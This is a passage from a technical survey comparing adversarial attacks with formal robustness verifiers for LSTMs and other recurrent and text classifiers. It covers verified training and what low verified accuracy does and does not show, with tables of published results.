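Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM cell with two outputs, whose input may lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2. The cell is robust if its second output is larger than its first for every input in that range. With one plane per product, Prover computes a lower bound of −0.11 on the second output minus the first, which is too low to prove robustness. Adjusting the weights raises the bound to 0.01, which is enough. The true minimum is about 0.10, so even the successful bound is well below it.

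This refinement raised the share of images that Prover could verify at $\varepsilon = 0.013$ from 39% to 89%. The network was a two-layer LSTM with 32 units per layer that read each digit in four slices.

### The same network under different verifiers

Lin and colleagues tested RNN-Guard, Prover and DeepPrism on LSTMs that classify MNIST digits, using 100 images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.012. The table gives the percentage of images that each tool verified. Prover and DeepPrism used one pair of planes per product, so Prover ran without its refinement.

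| Time steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

On the two-layer network, the verified share ranges from 25% to 68% depending on the tool. DeepPrism took 3.6 seconds there, Prover 3.0 and RNN-Guard 11.8. The tools differ less when Prover and DeepPrism both use several planes per product. Lin and colleagues say the choice of objective then has no significant effect, because gradient descent reaches similar results from either set of planes.

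How DeepPrism divides the rectangle matters much more. The next table shows results for the two-layer network at a budget of 0.020.

| Division of the rectangle | Images verified | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rectangles, vertical division | 7% | 17.1 |
| 2 triangles, either diagonal | 18% | 14.5 or 21.9 |
| 4 triangles | 20% | 22.1 |
| 2 rectangles, horizontal division | 28% | 19.5 |
| 4 rectangles | 54% | 21.7 |
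| 9 rectangles | 57% | 31.7 |
| 16 rectangles | 64% | 38.4 |

Finer division explains only part of this range. With two parts, the result varies from 7% to 28% depending on the direction of the cut, while going from four rectangles to 16 adds ten percentage points. The network and the budget are the same in every row. If the images are too, at least 64 of the 100 are robust, and a result of only seven is mostly due to the verifier's imprecision.

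With 16 rectangles, DeepPrism verified 96% of the images at a budget of 0.014. Those proofs also cover every smaller budget, so at least 96% of the images must be robust at the smaller budget of 0.012, provided that Lin and colleagues used the same trained network and images for both tables. The figures of 25%, 49% and 68% would then all come from a network that is robust on nearly every image. A low verified share is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, unless an attack has also succeeded on many of the inputs.

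### How errors build up over time

Each enclosing line or plane leaves a gap, and the resulting error carries over to later time steps. The errors also compound, because looser lines at one step widen the ranges at the next, and wider ranges force the verifier to use even looser lines. If the total input to a tanh unit lies between −1 and 1, the two parallel lines that Cert-RNN uses are 0.16 apart. If it lies between −2 and 2, they are 0.57 apart, so doubling the range more than triples the gap.

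Ryou and colleagues measured the effect on LSTMs trained on MNIST, with 32 units per layer and a perturbation budget of 0.01. The percentages refer to correctly classified images.

| Time steps | Layers | One plane | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

With one plane per product, deeper networks look less robust. With refinement they look slightly more robust, so the verifier caused the apparent decline. Ryou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks give the refinement more weights to adjust. Refinement recovers much less of the loss when the sequence grows from four steps to seven, and it is unclear from these results how much of the remaining drop is a real loss of robustness.

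POPQORN shows a similar trend as sequences get longer. For LSTMs with 32 units, the average $L_\infty$ radius it proved fell from 0.0202 with four steps to 0.0165 with seven and 0.0099 with 14, although the changes an attack needed did not get smaller.

This build-up also makes proofs about single time steps harder to interpret. Ko and colleagues calculated a radius for each point of a pen stroke and found that later points usually had larger radii. They took this to mean that later points affect the overall shape of the digit less. Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern with image slices but attributed it to the verifier, because errors in earlier slices pass through more steps. Both causes may contribute, and the radii alone are not enough to separate their effects.

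Ko and colleagues also applied the method to an LSTM that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. These examples are plausible, but differences in the verifier's precision between words could also affect such rankings.

### Splitting hidden units

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce the error by dividing the problem into cases. They start with POPQORN's bounds. If the proof fails, they choose a hidden unit whose total input may be negative or positive and consider the two cases separately. A ReLU is linear in each case, so the gap between its bounds disappears. The input is robust if the proof succeeds in both cases.

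A single split can let even interval arithmetic find the true maximum. In the two-step network at $\varepsilon = 0.14$, suppose the verifier treats positive and negative values of $x_1$ separately. In the positive case, $b_1$ is zero and $a_2$ is at most $0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38$. In the negative case, $a_1$ is zero and $a_2$ is at most $9 \times 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.50$, which is the true maximum.

Splitting $k$ units can produce $2^k$ cases, so the choice of units matters. Lin and Hong rank the units with SHAP, which estimates how much each hidden unit contributes to the correct class's score. They keep the top five and split those from the earliest time steps first, because a tighter range at an early step also tightens the ranges at later steps. They allow at most 31 splits, which is enough to split on all five units in every branch.

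For smooth functions such as tanh, splitting the range reduces the gap but doesn't remove it, and zero is not always the best place to split. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong split at the point that minimizes the total area between the enclosing lines.

They raised the budget for each of 50 samples in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds first failed, then tested whether splitting could complete the proof at that budget. The table shows how many proofs they recovered for simple recurrent networks with 64 hidden units that read CIFAR-10 images as sequences. POPQORN's bounds eventually failed on all 50 samples in every setting.

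| Time steps | ReLU network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Recovery falls as the sequence gets longer. Lin and Hong explain that more error builds up over a longer sequence, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of it. These counts do not measure verified accuracy, because a recovered sample may have gained only 0.001 in proved radius. The 50 samples also include any that the network misclassified, since the proof covers the label the network first gave, whether or not it is correct.

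For LSTMs on MNIST, the share of failed proofs that splitting recovered rose and then fell as the number of time steps grew. Across four network sizes, splitting recovered 70 of 127 failed proofs with one time step, 112 of 176 with two, 89 of 200 with four and 42 of 200 with seven. Every extra step adds more gates, each with its own gap.

### The scale reached so far

Published proofs cover fairly small networks and short sequences. The table lists the largest settings tested. Unless a row describes only one network, its largest network and longest sequence were not tested together.

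| Verifier | Type of network | Largest size | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | LSTM on MNIST | 128 units | 14 steps |
| Prover | LSTM on spoken digits | 2 layers of 32 units | 14.7 steps on average |
| Prover | LSTM on motion-sensor data | 4 layers of 256 units | 6 seconds, in half-second windows |
| DeepPrism | LSTM on MNIST | 128 units, or 3 layers of 32 | 7 steps |
| Lin and Hong | Simple recurrent network | 128 units | 45 steps |
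| Lin and Hong | LSTM on MNIST | 32 units | 7 steps |

Verifying a speech model also requires bounds for the preprocessing, which squares the strength of each frequency and later takes a logarithm. Ryou and colleagues enclose each curve between two straight lines and keep the lower line for the square from going below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. When they used intervals for these two operations instead and kept the same LSTM, the share of spoken digits that Prover verified without refinement fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

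These speech proofs cover only tiny changes. At −80 dB, the attacker may change each sample by at most 0.01% of the recording's peak. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, Prover with refinement verified 75% of the recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. A 16-bit audio file cannot store changes this small, because its smallest step is about −90 dB even when the recording uses the full range. In that format, the proofs at −110 dB and −100 dB rule out only changes that an attacker could not save to the file.

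## How far apart are attack and proof for sequence models?

For some LSTMs, the share of inputs that withstand an attack is within two percentage points of the share that a verifier proves robust. For other recurrent networks, an attack needs changes more than 30 times as large as those a verifier can prove harmless. Much of this difference comes from training. Networks trained to suit a particular verifier leave few inputs undecided, meaning neither successfully attacked nor proved robust, while networks trained in other ways often leave most inputs undecided.

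### Both limits on twelve recurrent networks

Ko and colleagues measured the proved radius and the attack distance for seven simple recurrent networks and five LSTMs, all trained to classify MNIST digits. They computed the proved radius with POPQORN and the attack distance with an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The networks read each image in 4, 7 or 14 slices, one per time step. The table gives average distances under $L_\infty$ for five of the networks.

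| Network | Time steps | Units | Proved radius | CLEVER estimate | Change found by attack | Attack ÷ proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Simple | 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 38 |
| LSTM | 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |

Ko and colleagues also give the standard deviation of the distances across images. For the first network, it is 0.0047 for the proved radius and 0.1372 for the attack.

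These figures limit how many images can be either proved robust or broken at a given budget. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of a set of values can lie $k$ or more standard deviations above the average, and the same holds below it. A budget of 0.1 is 17 standard deviations above the first network's average proved radius, so POPQORN can prove fewer than 0.4% of the images robust at that budget. It is 1.14 standard deviations below the attack's average, so the attack can break at most 44%. If both averages cover the same images, more than half are neither proved robust nor broken at 0.1.

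The gap widens on longer sequences, probably mainly because the proofs get weaker. From the 4-step LSTM to the 14-step one, the average proved radius halves, while the change found by the attack grows by about a quarter. If the longer network were half as robust, a good attack should have needed smaller changes. But the attack could also have become weaker, because gradients can vanish over many steps, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the proofs.

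Under $L_2$, both distances fall as the number of steps grows, partly because each distance is a limit per time step and splitting the same image into more slices gives more steps to change. For the same two LSTMs, the largest total change these limits allow falls from 0.46 to 0.22 for the proofs but rises from 2.7 to 3.4 for the attack.

The attack may be loose too, because it reduces the size of the change only after it has found an adversarial example. With changes of 0.1 per pixel, Deka and colleagues' greedy attack made another simple recurrent network misclassify at least two thirds of the MNIST images it had classified correctly. The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at most 44% at that size on the first network in the table. The two networks differ, so this does not prove that smaller adversarial changes exist for Ko and colleagues' network, but running a fixed-budget attack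 on it would be a useful check.

CLEVER estimates the smallest harmful change from sampled gradients, but it doesn't resolve the question. Under $L_\infty$, its scores are only about a third as large as the distances found by the attack, although Ko and colleagues describe the two as similar. Under $L_1$ the two are closer, and some CLEVER scores are too high. For the simple network with 14 steps and 64 units, the average score is 2.60, while the attack found harmful changes averaging 2.11. If both averages cover the same images, CLEVER overestimates the average smallest harmful change by at least 0.49.

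### Trying every allowed edit

Researchers can sometimes measure how far an attack on a text model falls short of the worst case by running the model on every permitted version of an input. Zhang and colleagues did this for classifiers of news articles and film reviews, and compared each model's accuracy in the worst case with its accuracy under HotFlip, the gradient-based search for character and word swaps. The table covers their character-level models after normal training.

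| Task | Permitted edits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | True robust accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Swap neighbours, replace | 87.5% | 71.5% | 60.1% | 11.4 |
| News | Delete, replace | 87.5% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 16.5 |
| News | Insert, replace | 87.5% | 79.1% | 59.0% | 20.1 |
| Reviews | Swap neighbours, replace | 77.0% | 36.5% | 23.0% | 13.5 |
| Reviews | Delete, replace | 77.0% | 50.7% | 25.8% | 24.9 |
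| Reviews | Insert, replace | 77.0% | 51.0% | 24.4% | 26.6 |

HotFlip therefore overstated these models' robustness by 11 to 27 points. For a word-level model of reviews, with edits such as replacing a word with a synonym or duplicating a word, the difference was 4.5 to 12.4 points.

All of these models are convolutional networks. The training method Zhang and colleagues tested could not handle recurrent networks because it required the first layer to be linear or convolutional. In 2021, the same group published a method for LSTMs in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*.

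The attacker in these tests is also weaker than a real one. In the news articles, each kind of edit could occur at most twice and only within the first 30 or 35 characters. In the reviews, edits could occur anywhere, but each kind only once. Without such restrictions, up to four deletions and one replacement can turn a 300-character text into more than 20 billion versions. If an attacker could make the same edits anywhere in a news article, the classifier's true robust accuracy would be at most the 59% to 63% in the table, and probably lower.

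### Training against the attack that does the testing

An attack becomes a much worse measure of robustness once the model has trained on it. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional classifiers on short film reviews in four ways, then tested them on every combination of up to three typos, each replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

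| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Typos found by HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Verified training | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

HotFlip broke 62% of the reviews that could be broken when the model was trained normally, but only 8% when it was trained on HotFlip's typos. The second model had mostly learned to withstand the typos that HotFlip tends to choose, much as image classifiers trained on FGSM can withstand FGSM but still fail under PGD. If HotFlip were the only test, this model would look slightly more robust than the one with verified training, although its true robust accuracy is 47 points lower.

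Some of the missed examples were simple. HotFlip could not change a classifier's answer on "you 've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" switched the classification from negative to positive. The sentence has 26 letters, each with one permitted replacement, so testing every one-letter typo would have taken only 26 runs of the model.

Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal on film reviews. With insertions and replacements allowed, a model trained on HotFlip's edits had 70.4% accuracy under HotFlip and 33.4% true robust accuracy. A model trained with their mixture of search and bounds had lower accuracy under HotFlip, at 65.0%, but higher true robust accuracy, at 55.2%.

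Training on HotFlip's edits does not always have this effect. On news articles it raised true robust accuracy from about 60% to between 82.6% and 84.9%, and HotFlip then overstated robustness by only 0.8 to 3.3 points. The number of permitted versions of each text doesn't fully explain the contrast. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the difference after HotFlip training was 3.9 points for news articles, which had up to 260,282 versions each, and 49.1 points for film reviews, which had up to 1,436,026. But Zhang and colleagues found differences of 29 to 37 points on reviews with only two edits allowed. Length may matter more, because a single typo can change the one word that decides a short review, while a news article usually has other words that indicate the same topic.

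These results show the weakness of one fast attack. A search that ran the model on more of the candidates would have found some of the examples this attack missed.

### Training a network to be provable

Verified training uses a verifier's bounds as part of the training loss. If $\bar{J}(x, y)$ is an upper limit on the loss over every allowed change to $x$, training minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\, J(x, y) + \kappa\, \bar{J}(x, y),$$

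where $\kappa$ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. PGD training replaces the worst loss with the highest loss that an attack has found, which may be too low. Verified training replaces it with a limit that may be too high.

Huang and colleagues calculate this limit on the loss by giving the correct class the lowest score its bounds allow and every other class the highest. Suppose interval arithmetic places the correct class's score between 2 and 5 and the only other score between −1 and 1. The calculation uses 2 and 1, which gives a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$. Training then changes the weights to widen the gap between these two scores. It can do this by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds, and both make robustness easier to prove.

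The verifier first has to turn a set of permitted words into ranges of numbers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) forms a box from the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate among the permitted words. If the two permitted words have embeddings $(0.1, 0.5)$ and $(0.3, 0.2)$, the box also contains $(0.3, 0.5)$, which is not the embedding of either word. To reduce this excess, Jia and colleagues pass the embeddings through an additional layer before calculating the box, so that the network can learn to place similar words closer together. Without that layer, or with the box calculated before it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% verified accuracy on their development data.

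A box is too large if the attacker may change only a few symbols, because it lets every position change at once. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape. If two swaps change the embeddings by $d_1$ and $d_2$, then

$$x + d_1 + d_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2d_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2d_2).$$

The text with both swaps therefore lies halfway between two points that each change one position by twice the normal amount. For up to $\delta$ swaps, the verifier can use a shape whose corners are the original text and each single swap stretched by a factor of $\delta$. This shape contains every permitted text, and its number of corners does not grow with $\delta$.

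A simpler way to guarantee robustness to synonyms is to give all similar words the same embedding. Jia and colleagues found that this would lose too much information. Each word is similar to the next in a long chain, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### An LSTM with a gap of 1.7 points

Jia and colleagues tested verified training on IMDB film reviews, where the attacker could replace any number of words, each with one of up to eight similar words. They based the permitted replacements on the original review alone, because if each replacement allowed new ones, the meaning could drift and the allowed set would be hard to define. The median review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions, too many to try them all. They computed the upper limit with a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 altered reviews and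 combines and changes them over 40 rounds, and the lower limit with interval arithmetic. The table gives both limits for a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | LSTM: under attack | LSTM: verified | Convolutional: under attack | Convolutional: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.9% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random replacements | 33.0% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.3% |
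| Verified training | 64.7% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

After verified training, the attack and the proof leave only 1.7% of the reviews undecided for the LSTM. Interval arithmetic is the least precise of the common proof methods, but its result is close to the attack's here because the training adapted the LSTM to it. The small gap is therefore not evidence that interval arithmetic is precise on LSTMs in general.

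These limits are close enough to show that the convolutional network is more robust than the LSTM by at least 9.5 points on these reviews. Its true robust accuracy is at least 74.2%, while the LSTM's is at most 64.7%. Jia and colleagues note that bounds may loosen along an LSTM's long chain of calculations. This may have made the LSTM harder to train, but imprecise measurement can't explain the final difference, because the attack succeeded against the LSTM on reviews where no proof of robustness was therefore possible.

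Verified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. But testing became much faster. Calculating the bounds for 1,000 reviews took five seconds with this network, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

Training with bounds that are too loose can greatly reduce clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a character-level review classifier with bounds for swaps and replacements, its true robust accuracy rose from 23.0% to 47.0%, but its clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.8%. For news articles with similar edits, training with bounds alone gave 86.9% true robust accuracy, about the same as their mixed method.

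### What does a verified accuracy near zero mean?

The LSTM with normal training and the one trained on random replacements both have a verified accuracy of 0.0%. The attack reduced the first model's accuracy to 6.9%, so that model is fragile. The second withstood the attack on 33.0% of reviews, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 33.0%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might reduce the upper figure and that the bounds might be loose.

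Huang and colleagues' results on synonyms show that low verified accuracy can be due almost entirely to the proof method. When an attacker could replace up to three words, a normally trained network was truly robust on 69.8% of film reviews, close to the 71.3% estimated with the HotFlip attack. Yet they report that interval bounds failed on most examples unless the network had been trained for them. They suspected that synonyms lay too far apart in the embedding space, which made the starting shape too large. With embeddings that place synonyms closer together, the share of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%. True robust accuracy also rose, so tighter bounds explain only part of that gain.

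The proof is often looser than the attack for normally trained networks, but when a network has been trained against one attack, that attack may be the looser of the two. Both can also be loose on the same network. With typos instead of synonyms, HotFlip overstated a normally trained network's robustness by 26 points, and the interval bounds were also loose.

The gap between attack and proof affects claims about defences. RNN-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, compares recurrent networks trained with its verifier's bounds with networks trained by other methods, against an attacker who can change the embeddings at every time step. Training with the bounds gave a verified accuracy 15.47 to 67.65 percentage points higher. Where the difference was largest, the other network's verified accuracy was therefore at most 32.35%. Zhang and colleagues conclude from certifying existing defences that those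 defences lack robustness to attacks on many steps.

Low verified accuracy doesn't establish that the other networks are fragile. Zhang and colleagues write that imprecise bounds can cause robust inputs to be "incorrectly proven to be non-robust", but failing to prove that an input is robust doesn't prove that it is non-robust. The comparison also favours RNN-Guard's training, which adjusts a network to make those particular bounds tight. Zhang and colleagues also report adaptive evaluations that support their method, and the claim of fragility needs evidence of that kind.

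One experiment by Jia and colleagues shows that verified accuracy can be a misleading way to compare defences. They trained an attention-based model to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI task).

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Random replacements | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Verified training | 73.7% | 72.4% |

Verified training beats training with random replacements by 71 points in verified accuracy but by only 2.9 points under attack. The two models could be almost equally robust, or the one trained with random replacements could be far weaker than it appeared under the genetic attack, so the only firm advantage of the verified model is that its robustness has a proof. Training with random replacements and normal training also have the same verified accuracy, although their accuracy under attack differs by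 30 points.

Another possible reason for a low figure in RNN-Guard's setting is that the attacker can also move embeddings to points that match no word.

### Comparing verifiers without an attack

A study can show that one verifier is better than another without running any attack. If both are sound, the one that proves more inputs robust is more precise on that network. Lin and colleagues chose the weighting in DeepPrism's objective similarly, by searching in steps of 0.001 for the value that gave the highest average lower bound on the margin. A higher lower bound is better whatever the true margin is.

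But the only upper limit such comparisons give on robustness is clean accuracy. On an LSTM that reads MNIST digits in seven steps, DeepPrism could not prove robustness for 47% of the images at a budget of 0.012, and the verification results alone do not show whether those images have adversarial examples. Ko and colleagues' attack on an LSTM with the same number of steps and units needed an average change of 0.26, about 22 times this budget, which suggests that an attack at 0.012 might succeed on few of them. However, the two LSTMs were trained separately, and an average is weak evidence about the most fragile images.

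Without an attack on the same images, readers also cannot tell how many more a better verifier could prove robust. Of the 100 images, 47 remain unproved. If PGD broke 40 of them, a better verifier could prove at most seven more, so improving the bounds would help little. If PGD broke none, the verifier might be missing nearly half of the robust images. PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts would need 23,500 gradient evaluations for those 47 images, which is a small computation for an LSTM with 32 units.
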